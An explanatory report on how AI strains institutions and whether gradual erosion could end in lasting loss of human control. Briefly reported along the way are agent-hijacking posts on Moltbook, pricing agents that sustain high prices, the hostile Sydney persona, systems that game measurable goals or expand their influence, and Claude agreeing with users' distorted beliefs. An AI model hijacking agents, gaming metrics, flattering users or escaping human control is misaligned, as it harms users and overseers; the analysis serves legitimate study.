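The six cases have much in common, but they differ in how much harm anyone has measured and whether a single party could have prevented it.

| Case | What the institution relied on | What AI changed | Strongest evidence of harm | How people responded | Could one party have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing software | Sellers gain customers by undercutting | Software notices and matches a price cut quickly | Margins almost 40% higher in small German petrol markets where every station adopted it | Lawsuits, settlements and new state laws on shared software | In a two-station town, apparently. Across a country, no |
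| Job applications and peer review | A tailored letter or detailed review takes effort | Either takes seconds | Tailored letters stopped predicting good work on one freelance platform | Employers relied more on past ratings, and conferences set traps | No |
| Public comments and courts | Few people send long, well-argued documents | Almost anyone can | Docket entries from self-represented cases up 158% per court | Warnings, page limits and calls for investigation | The Los Angeles email campaign, yes. The growth in filings, no |
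| Public debate | People who agree are mostly independent | One operator can run many varied accounts | AI persuades people in experiments, but nobody has shown an effect on an election | Platforms and researchers look for coordinated accounts | Each campaign, yes. General distrust, no |
| Machine-written text | Somebody checked the facts before publishing them | AI systems repeat and learn from unchecked text | Activity on Stack Overflow down 25%, and state media shift models' answers | Some publishers blocked AI crawlers | A single error, yes. The whole loop, no |
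| Moltbook | No established institution | Agents post to one another directly | Some posts tried to hijack agents, but no study found that agents' ratings harmed people | The site changed its rules and its checklist | Mostly, because one company ran the site |

Most of these institutions depended on some task being slow or laborious, such as noticing a rival's price cut, tailoring a letter or writing a legal complaint. Few of these limits were designed as safeguards. When AI removed them, there was usually no rule to enforce and no official responsible for finding a replacement.

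The evidence of harm is strongest for pricing, where researchers compared actual margins in areas with and without the software. For job applications, the estimate of harm to able workers comes from a simulation. Nobody has shown that AI caused the growth in court filings, and the evidence for AI swarms is weaker still. So not all six cases are confirmed examples of erosion.

The cases also differ in whether anyone intends harm. Somebody has to decide to run a swarm, publish propaganda for chatbots to find, or send a regulator emails in other people's names, and punishing that person can end the campaign. A station owner who buys pricing software or an applicant who asks a chatbot for a letter usually intends no harm and often benefits. Punishment is a poor remedy in such cases because it would fall on millions of people, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

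The cases could also make one another worse. A flawed study might pass an AI-written review, enter the training data of a chatbot, and end up in a comment to a regulator. Each step is plausible, but none of the studies of these cases traced an error through all three steps.

### Tests of single models miss interactions

A developer can test a model before releasing it, but the harms in most of these cases depend on what other people and systems do afterwards. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, examined the easiest version of this problem, in which one organisation chooses and configures all of the agents. Even then, safe agents can form an unsafe group, and the report describes six ways in which it can fail:

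- One agent's mistake passes to the others and grows.
- Agents misunderstand each other, lose information or get stuck in a loop.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents agree with each other's mistakes instead of checking them.
- An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another knows or wants.
- Each agent pursues a sensible goal, but the combined result is poor.

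In one example, an agent that processes new employees has to coordinate with agents that open computer accounts and set up payroll. If it passes on the wrong start date, the other two may follow their instructions perfectly and still lock the employee out or pay the wrong amount. Testing the payroll agent alone would not reveal this problem, because the agent did the right thing with the date it received.

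Reid and colleagues recommend starting with simulations, then gradually exposing the system to real work, and comparing several kinds of evidence throughout. This is sensible advice for an employer, but a petrol station can't follow most of it because it doesn't have its competitors' software and can't ask them to join a trial. The competitors' software matters because, in the experiments with pricing agents, the same kind of agent kept prices high against some competitors and close to the competitive level against others.

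A regulator also cannot test every combination of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Any realistic test leaves out most combinations, and updating one agent makes some earlier results out of date. Testing can still find common problems, particularly if a few products dominate a market, but passing a test is weak evidence about untested combinations.

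### The costs fall on other people

Even a company that knows about a risk may have little reason to reduce it. Imagine that better citation checks would cost a chatbot company $1 million a year and save courts and opposing lawyers $3 million. The checks would be worthwhile overall, but the company would pay for them and receive none of the savings. If its competitors don't add the checks, it may also lose customers to cheaper or faster products.

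Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts who is most vulnerable to 24 kinds of AI risk and who is most responsible for dealing with them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median vulnerability rating for AI users and for other affected people was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. For most risks, affected people were rated only 2 or 3 for responsibility, while developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it were rated 4 or 5.

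This mismatch also exists in other industries. Airline passengers, for example, are exposed to crashes but aren't expected to inspect the engines. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, points out that other dangerous industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which give the responsible parties a reason to protect the people exposed. For AI, such arrangements are new or don't exist yet.

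The owner of a whole platform sometimes has better incentives. Moltbook's operator could limit spam because it controlled the site and would suffer if people lost interest. But ownership doesn't guarantee good judgement. Freelancer.com makes money by matching employers with workers, yet it gave every worker a tool that helped make their proposals less informative. It may have thought that making proposals easier to write was worth this loss of information, or it may not have expected the effect. Courts and public debate have no such owner.

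### No clear start and no clear culprit

The US stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a contrast, because interacting programs contributed to a failure that everyone could see. Prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and exchanges had time-stamped records of the trades. US regulators later traced the start of the crash to a large sale of futures contracts that began shortly after 2:30 pm, and found that futures prices stopped falling after trading paused automatically for five seconds.

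On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule that halted trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. The regulators did not need to settle who was to blame. US prosecutors did not charge a London trader with contributing to the crash until 2015, and people still argue about how much he mattered. The regulators could act quickly because the harm was obvious, a halt could interrupt it, and one authority could impose the rule on all the exchanges.

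Trading halts can also cause problems. A sharp fall in share prices on 24 August 2015 set off more than 1,200 halts, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which made it harder for traders to price those funds. But this problem was visible too, so the exchanges and their regulator could adjust the rules.

Gradual erosion gives people much less evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a journal's reviewers catch 80% of serious errors, and this rate falls by 2% of its previous level each year. The journal checks 400 flawed papers a year to measure the rate. In the first year it falls from 80% to 78.4%, but with samples of this size, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 5.6 percentage points between two years. An editor who compares each year with the one before will probably never notice a problem, even though after 20 years the reviewers catch only 53% of errors.

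The editor would have a much better chance of noticing the decline by comparing every year with the first. After five years, the total fall would be nearly 8 points, which is too large to dismiss as chance. This comparison requires someone to have started measuring before the decline began and kept the same definition of a serious error, which few institutions do. Freelancer.com is an exception, partly by accident, because it had recorded years of proposals, bids and ratings before ChatGPT appeared.

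Even when a problem is measured clearly, there may be no one to hold responsible. A court can fine a lawyer for an invented citation, but it can't fine anyone for the large increase in documents filed by self-represented people. The developers made a useful product, the plaintiffs exercised a right, and Congress merely failed to add judges. Saeri and colleagues warn that shared responsibility can become an "accountability sink", in which each party can reasonably point to the others. They also see a benefit, because each party can add a safeguard that catches what the others miss. Which of these happens probably depends on whether each party has a specific duty that someone else can check.

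### Weakened institutions have to respond

AI can strain the institutions that would have to deal with its effects. A factory that pollutes a river, by contrast, does not usually make the environmental regulator less competent. Governments rely on published research to decide which AI risks are serious, and the conferences that publish much of this research are struggling to review it. An agency that wants to regulate AI has to invite public comments, which AI can write. People harmed by AI may have to sue in courts that are already busy with AI-assisted filings.

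Competition between developers can add to this. Saeri and colleagues observe that it gives companies a reason to spend less on precautions and to press governments for weaker rules. Their experts regarded developers and governing bodies as the two groups most responsible for reducing AI risks. Competition could therefore weaken both at once, even though each is supposed to make up for the other's failures.

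So far, the evidence for such a spiral is mostly indirect. US federal courts have handled many more self-represented cases without a clear slowdown. Institutions have also caught one another's mistakes, as when a higher court threw out an order in a case that involved fabricated case law. These checks work while some institutions still function well enough to examine the others. They would be less reliable if the same cause weakened several institutions at once, as widespread use of similar AI systems could.

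### Why the outcome depends on how people respond

A larger number of fakes does not by itself determine how much damage they do. Imagine a charity that receives messages asking for help. Acting on a genuine message does 10 units of good, and acting on a fake wastes 30, because the money is gone and the charity has to investigate. If $p$ is the share of messages that are genuine, acting on an unchecked message is worthwhile on average when

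$$10p - 30(1-p) > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > 0.75$. More generally, if a genuine message brings a gain $G$ and a fake a loss $L$, the share has to be above $L/(G+L)$.

| Situation | Genuine messages | Fakes | Share genuine | Total gain from acting on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 | 20 | 80% | 200 |
| 20 more fakes arrive | 80 | 40 | 67% | −400 |
| A filter removes half the fakes | 80 | 20 | 80% | 200 |
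| The filter also blocks a quarter of the genuine messages | 60 | 20 | 75% | 0 |

With the extra fakes, the charity does better to ignore every message than to act on all of them, even though two-thirds are still genuine. If it ignores them all, the 80 genuine senders get nothing. A good filter restores the original gain. The careless filter avoids the loss of 400 but leaves the charity no better off than if it ignored every message. It is also unfair to the 20 genuine senders whose messages it blocks.

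Honest senders can cause the same result by giving up. If 20 of the original 80 stop writing because they expect nobody to believe them, and the number of fakes stays at 20, the gain is again zero. If more stop, the gain becomes negative, so the charity has more reason to ignore messages and the remaining senders have more reason to stop writing. This spiral can continue even if no new fakes arrive.

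If the charity stops acting on messages, fakers gain nothing by sending them, and some will leave. The share of genuine messages may then rise above 75%, the charity may start to respond again, and the fakers may return. The share could hover near that threshold, where the charity still reads its messages but gets almost no benefit from them. An observer who looked only for a collapse would miss this. Something similar may have happened on Freelancer.com, where employers still gave tailored proposals some weight after tailoring had stopped predicting good work.

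The charity could also check each message instead of filtering or guessing. If a check costs 2 units and always gives the right answer, checking all 120 messages in the second row costs 240 and leaves a gain of 560, more than the charity earned by trusting everyone before the extra fakes arrived. Checking stops being worthwhile when it costs more than about 6.7 units per message. AI-made fakes are therefore a serious problem if they take as much effort to check as the original work, as critics of AI-written peer reviews fear.

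People also have different thresholds. Someone who would lose 10 from a fake can act when just over half of messages are genuine, while someone who would lose 90 needs more than 90% to be genuine. As fakes become more common, those with the most to lose stop acting on messages first. Trust across the group can then decline gradually, even though each person switches abruptly from acting on messages to ignoring them.

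These numbers are invented, and few real institutions could state their own threshold. The calculation also assumes that people have only one source of messages, but a reader who no longer trusts what strangers post online can go to a source with a better record.

### A newspaper's experiment with AI fakes

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested whether readers do this. They worked with Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two quizzes, assigned at random. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated. The other showed real pictures and asked which countries they came from. Readers got 28% of answers right in the AI quiz, compared with 88% in the other, so the AI quiz showed them convincingly how hard fakes are to spot.

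Readers who took the AI quiz became 0.31 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation. They also trusted the news slightly less, including Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. Trust across outlets and social media platforms fell by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, though an earlier version of the paper (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reported a fall of 0.1.

But these readers used the newspaper more. Among the roughly 6,000 people whose browsing the researchers could follow, those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often over the next three days. Over two weeks, the increase averaged about 1.5%. After five months, their subscription rate was about 1.1 percentage points higher than the other group's. Only a few per cent of subscribers had cancelled, so this difference amounts to about a third fewer cancellations.

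Campante and colleagues explain how trust in a newspaper can fall while demand for it rises. AI fakes make every source less reliable, but a newspaper that checks its pictures loses less reliability than its alternatives. Using the charity's numbers, if 98% of a newspaper's reports are sound, acting on one gains 9.2 units on average, and if 80% of social media posts are sound, acting on one gains 2. Suppose fakes reduce these shares to 96% and 67%. Acting on a newspaper report then gains 8.4 units, while acting on a post loses about 3, so the newspaper's advantage grows from about 7 units to more than 11.

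The experiment is good evidence that fakes need not make people give up on all news. It is weaker evidence about the public as a whole, because 94% of the participants subscribed to the newspaper, and participants rated their trust in it at 2.9 out of 3 on average. Visits rose among heavy readers but hardly changed among light ones. People who rarely read a newspaper, or who distrust all of them, might respond to the same quiz by ignoring the news. One of the researchers works for Süddeutsche Zeitung, which benefits from the finding, though the random assignment and the records of visits and subscriptions leave less room for bias than a survey alone would.

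It is also unclear how the effect would develop over time. In a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026, those who had taken the AI quiz were no more concerned about misinformation than the others. The effect of a short quiz wears off, but people who keep encountering fakes may stay worried or get used to them.

Most people will never take such a quiz, and they may not notice AI images. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photo or a similar AI-generated image, which sometimes had a label. On average, the picture barely affected demand for the outlet's newsletter, and participants remembered its source poorly. The German readers may have responded because the quiz had them try to spot fakes and fail, which an ordinary article doesn't do.

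A larger experiment could help distinguish awareness of deepfakes from skill at spotting them. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' experiments, it involves about 150,000 subscribers of a large German news outlet. One group gets an article and a quiz on how to recognise deepfake videos. If readers learn to tell fake videos from real ones, they would be better able to filter out fakes and would also have more reason to be careful.

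If people do turn to trusted newspapers, this will protect readers who can pay for them but make it harder for new outlets to become established. Campante and colleagues extend their model to prices and find that reliable outlets gain market power, so they can charge more. A new local news site might be just as accurate but lack a reputation, like the new freelancers who lost out when employers began to rely on past ratings.

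### What surveys of trust can show

Opinion polls are one place where damage from AI to trust in institutions might already appear. They show low trust in many institutions, but much of the decline happened long before generative AI. Gallup found that 72% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 1976, 32% in 2016 and 28% in 2025. In polls compiled by the Pew Research Center, 77% of people trusted the US federal government most of the time or always in 1964, and that share has not been above 30% since 2007.

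More recent international figures don't show a sudden change either. The Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report*, which surveys dozens of countries, put overall trust in news at 40% in 2023, 2024 and 2025, the first three years after ChatGPT's release.

These polls don't rule out an effect of AI. Wars, elections, inflation and the pandemic also affect trust, and could easily mask a small effect of AI. The German experiment avoids this problem because it compared two groups that lived through the same events and differed only in which quiz they took, whereas a national poll has no such comparison group. A steady average can also hide opposite changes, for instance if people trust established newspapers more and unfamiliar websites less.

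Lower trust is not always harmful, either. In the charity example, ignoring unchecked messages is the right decision once fewer than three-quarters are genuine. A more useful measure would be whether people trust reliable sources and distrust unreliable ones. By that standard, the German results are mixed but fairly mild. On a scale from 0 to 3, the AI quiz lowered trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung by 0.02 and in the tabloid Bild by 0.05, so the gap between them widened slightly.

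### What 272 experts expect

Without good measurements of these risks, governments often have to rely on expert judgement. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks.

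The study defines multi-agent risks as those arising from agents' incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, or from the structure of the whole system, which can lead to cascading failures and new security problems. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that they adopt practical, cost-effective ones.

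The experts rated five other risks as the most severe: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The fifth of these averaged 3.44 out of 5 for severity, so multi-agent risks scored no higher than that. Assuming practical safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for all 24 risks and above 10% for only five, none of them multi-agent risks, so their estimate for multi-agent risks was between 5% and 10%.

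The study spreads structural risks over several categories, so this does not mean that the experts dismissed them. Competition between developers or states, which is partly structural, tied for the highest severity. Experts gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards and 7% with them. When all 272 experts chose their three greatest concerns, 22% included the loss of a shared sense of reality, which overlaps with several of the harms to public debate and shared knowledge.

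The experts' comments show more disagreement than the averages do. One feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents and depend on them too much to switch them off. Another thought that interactions between agents mainly make other risks worse, and that transparency and ordinary controls could deal with many of the dangers. Experts also disagreed about how responsible the companies that provide computing power and data are. One held them highly responsible because agents' requests pass through their services, which could demand proof of identity for sensitive requests. Saeri and colleagues point out that more data won't settle this kind of dispute, because it is partly about how much blame a distant contributor to a harm deserves.

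The probabilities are also less alarming than they first appear. "Catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy worldwide, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is not a 10% chance of a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. The definitions differ too much for a direct comparison, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

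The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates. People who work on AI risk are probably more worried about it than other AI researchers, and they rated the areas they had chosen to work in. Of those the team invited directly or through colleagues' recommendations, only 20% took part. Almost four-fifths of the experts who gave a region were from Europe or North America, so the results are weak evidence of how people elsewhere see these risks.

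The study may instead understate the risk of gradual erosion. Saeri and colleagues note that it may be easier to imagine a security disaster reaching one of their thresholds than a slow social change. The study also covers only the period up to 2030. A decline like the one at the imaginary journal would have reduced the reviewers' success rate by less than 8 points in five years, and most experts would reasonably have called that a minor harm.

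## Whether gradual erosion could end in a lasting loss of human control

Most of the damage in the six cases looks repairable. An employer who no longer learns much from letters can test applicants, and a legislature can restrict a kind of pricing software. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that such damage could accumulate until people have too little influence left to repair it. This would not require any AI system to rebel or deceive anyone.

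*Gradual Disempowerment* gives the fullest version of the argument, which has five main premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes, attention and consent.
2. AI reduces this need by doing work that people do now.
3. Competition penalises companies, states and individuals that keep people involved where AI is cheaper or better.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
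5. The combined loss may be irreversible, because people need influence to win influence back.

The first premise covers two kinds of human influence over institutions. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions by being necessary, since a government that ruins its workforce collects less tax. The second kind may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because every large society so far has needed people.

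### Losing influence over the economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies mostly make things people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer be people's main source of income.

People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people spend 70 of them. Later it produces 1,000, and people spend 140. They are twice as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14%, so companies have much less reason to plan around them. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this relative disempowerment.

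Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, could occur because some necessities, such as land, are in limited supply. Suppose rent on all land always takes 10% of output and people use half the land, so they pay 5% of output in rent. When output is 100 units, they pay 5 of the 70 units they spend. When output is 1,000, they pay 50 of 140. If output then reached 5,000 while their spending reached only 200, the same land would cost them 250, more than they have.

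Owning the land seems to offer people some protection, because they would receive the rent. But the English landed aristocracy started in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution, an example *Gradual Disempowerment* takes from Millidge (2025). Many aristocrats stayed rich, so the example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. Ownership also depends on the state continuing to enforce property rights.

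Wages may give little warning. In a simplified model in the paper, they rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave fewer people able to do those jobs and give employers another reason to automate.

### Losing influence over culture and the state

Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But a belief that destroyed its own communities tended to disappear with them. This limit would be weaker if AI systems could create, choose and spread culture by themselves.

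Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is a small early example of a pattern passing between models. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. People did much of the spreading, though, so the case doesn't show how culture would develop among models without people.

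Human culture could also flourish while losing its influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider distribution but remain marginalised within modern states.

States need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out decisions. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government could more easily ignore its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones.

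People would try to use one institution to correct another, but this can move the problem elsewhere. This is the paper's main answer to the objection that people would notice the problem and stop it. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but it makes people depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Companies can also use their profits to influence the government and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

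### Collapse, production webs and other routes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different route from small harms to catastrophe, which it calls accumulative risk. In this scenario, disruptions such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic instability weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The paper contrasts this with decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system.

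A moderate loss of resilience can greatly increase the danger. Suppose society faces one large shock a year, and the shock is bigger than $x$ with probability $e^{-x/10}$. If society can absorb any shock up to 50, the chance of a worse one is about 0.7% a year. If a series of disruptions halves this limit to 25, the chance rises to about 8%, roughly twelve times as high. This shows how separate harms could together make a collapse more likely, but it doesn't explain why the collapse would be permanent, since countries have recovered from wars, famines and financial crises.

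Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse. Shops could stay full and output could grow while people's influence shrank. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines this idea with accumulative risk. It defines gradual loss of control as a weakening that ends in a critical event, but in its example, AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford basic needs. Fragile power grids and banks would be early signs of accumulative risk, whereas early signs of disempowerment would appear in who makes decisions and whose money companies compete for.

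*Gradual Disempowerment* quotes several related scenarios from earlier writers on AI risk. In 2019, Paul Christiano expected that machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure, which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". For instance, a city might tell an AI system to reduce complaints about its buses, and the system might do so by making it harder to complain. Christiano also warned that training can produce systems that try to expand their own influence, and that these systems could eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

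In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with each other. An automated mine might sell metal to an automated factory, which makes machines for the mine. These companies outcompete companies that wait for people to make decisions, because they can act faster. Once the web can supply all its own needs, its companies have no commercial reason to protect people, for example from pollution. Little would change if one company kept its human managers, so the scenario passes the one-change test for a structural risk. But it requires automated mining, transport, energy and repairs, far more automation than any of the six cases involved.

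In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is a personal judgement and depends on every step of the scenario.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Oil-rich states are the paper's main evidence for the first premise. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxes from their citizens, so they can more easily ignore those citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while earning a great deal from it. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast some of the government's dependence on citizens that helped create them.

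Pensioners are also a problem for the premise. Most do no paid work, yet rich countries spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. A supporter of the argument could reply that governments still depend on workers, soldiers and officials who care about their parents. This may be right, but it is hard to test as long as every government depends on some people, and none of the six cases tests it.

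The cases are relevant to the second premise because they show AI doing work that people used to do, such as setting prices and writing reviews. But an institution can hand some tasks to AI and still need as many people. Many more people have brought cases in US federal courts without a lawyer since ChatGPT's release, and AI may be one reason. The cases therefore support the second premise well for particular tasks but much less for whole institutions.

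### Competition and slow adoption

The six cases support the third premise best. A petrol station that stopped using its pricing software would presumably lose profit, and an applicant who writes a letter without AI puts in more effort for the same chance of success. The law can add to the pressure to use AI, because employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but have few equivalent obligations when they use AI.

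But competition doesn't always favour AI. Readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung used the newspaper more after a quiz showed them how convincing AI fakes can be, so a reputation for human checking can be worth money. The premise that competition favours AI is most convincing where customers can't tell or don't care who did the work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that adoption is slow and that control stays with people and organisations. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to test it, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. The cases suggest that the speed of adoption depends on who makes the decision. Freelancers could start using ChatGPT in an afternoon, and employers soon gave less weight to their proposals. In the study of German petrol stations' margins, only about a fifth of stations appeared to have adopted pricing software.

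Slow adoption gives legislators and courts more time, but it doesn't refute an argument about gradual change. It also matters which people keep control. A company's directors could remain in charge of its AI systems while its workers lost their bargaining power and its customers could no longer get an explanation for a decision. Most people would then have lost control, though much less completely than the fifth premise describes.

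### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens people. He says that Kasirzadeh's account and *Gradual Disempowerment* both include feedback that worsens the losses but none that limits them. In his view, people would organise and fight. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

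He imagines societies splitting into "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy. He thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely because he expects regions with very different laws and institutions, such as the European Union, China and the United States, to take different paths.

People's expectations could also change the outcome. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the panic that ruins it, while a warning about AI can lead people to prevent what it predicts. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives.

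The six cases partly support him. People responded to pricing software with lawsuits and new laws, and to AI-written reviews with traps and penalties. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effects were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. A failed revolt can also strengthen the people in power. He accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest, and that people could still lose control permanently.

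Jedlička is also somewhat unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against excessive reliance on AI. It predicts that such measures would delay disempowerment but become harder to maintain. The more profitable a forbidden use of AI is, the more a company gains by evading the rule. A country that limits its use of AI may also lose power to countries that don't, in which case regional differences would offer little protection. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

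This dispute is largely about the fourth premise. The cases include separate examples of economic pressure, distorted public debate and overloaded public bodies, but no study has traced a loss of influence through all three domains. The claim that the losses would outpace people's responses remains conjecture.

### Loyal AI advisers

AI might make resistance easier. A capable AI adviser loyal to its user could read a 900-page bill, notice that it weakens the right to appeal, and explain this in a minute. If everyone had one, people would be much harder to mislead. The possible remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment* include a similar idea, AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with other AI systems.

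But individual loyalty does not solve collective-action problems. The assistants that overbooked the ten skin clinics in the earlier example were all loyal to their users. An adviser might correctly tell a manager that she has to replace her staff to save her company, even if she would prefer that no company did this. Advisers would help more if they could also negotiate binding agreements among their users, and the paper recommends work on tools for collective bargaining.

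Good advice is also of limited use to people who lack the power to act on it. A worker who understands how a law harms her still needs a vote that counts, a court that will hear her, or an employer who needs her work. Loyal AI advisers would therefore be most useful early, while people still have this leverage. People would also need to know that an adviser was loyal to them and not to the company that made it.

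### What 1.5 million conversations show

Current assistants do not always give people the advice they need. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used AI models to classify and summarise the conversations so that no person had to read them. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

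The term "situationally disempowered" applies to people to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill isn't enough, so a driver who relies on satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars isn't disempowered in this sense.

Because transcripts rarely show what a person values, the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could disempower the person. In severe examples, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence agencies were persecuting them, declared their partners abusive, or wrote their romantic messages word for word. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

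| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user had adopted value judgements that weren't their own | None detected |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but still above 0.01%. When Sharma and colleagues also counted moderate cases of all three kinds, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. It was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

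These rates are rough. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A rater who always chose "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Rare categories are also sensitive to small errors. If the classifier wrongly labelled 5 in every 10,000 harmless conversations as severe belief distortion, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The rates could also be too low, because the study didn't count people who acted on bad advice and never told Claude about it.

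In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the responses it scored highest barely changed how often such answers appeared. A company therefore can't assume that training its assistant to please users will also make it act in their interests.

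Even accurate data on how much individuals rely on AI would not establish that a society is losing control. Someone can ask a chatbot to write every message and still vote, strike or sue. A society could also lose control even if every chatbot user understood the world perfectly, because understanding alone doesn't give people power. Sharma and colleagues suggest that individual reliance could contribute to a loss of control because people who defer to AI might work faster and outcompete people who don't. More of the economy's important work would then fail to reflect human values, though the study didn't test this.

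The direction of the influence matters too. Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought. This can seriously harm them, but it pushes different people in different directions, so it doesn't by itself move a society towards one goal. It would be more worrying if an assistant gave millions of people the same political advice and they followed it.

### What would make the loss permanent

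In discussing the fifth premise of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's future and every realistic way of regaining it. Handing decisions to AI isn't enough to show this, because people may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the arrangement. Each step towards permanent loss needs its own evidence.

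Suppose a tax office has 100 inspectors who can check a return without AI. It stops training new ones, and 10% leave each year. After 5 years it has 59 left, and after 20 years about 12. If the office decides to rebuild, and each inspector can train one newcomer every two years, the number doubles in that time. Returning to 100 would take about a year and a half from 59 inspectors, and about six years from 12. Delay makes recovery slower, but recovery remains possible unless nobody is left to teach or somebody with enough power prevents it.

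The proponents' case for permanence is mainly about that second possibility. Past governments did terrible things, but they relied on people, so their subjects had some influence and a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. A government with automated tax revenue and security forces might not have this weakness. This is a coherent reason to expect a more durable loss, but no government is close to being this independent of its people, so there is no example to check it against.

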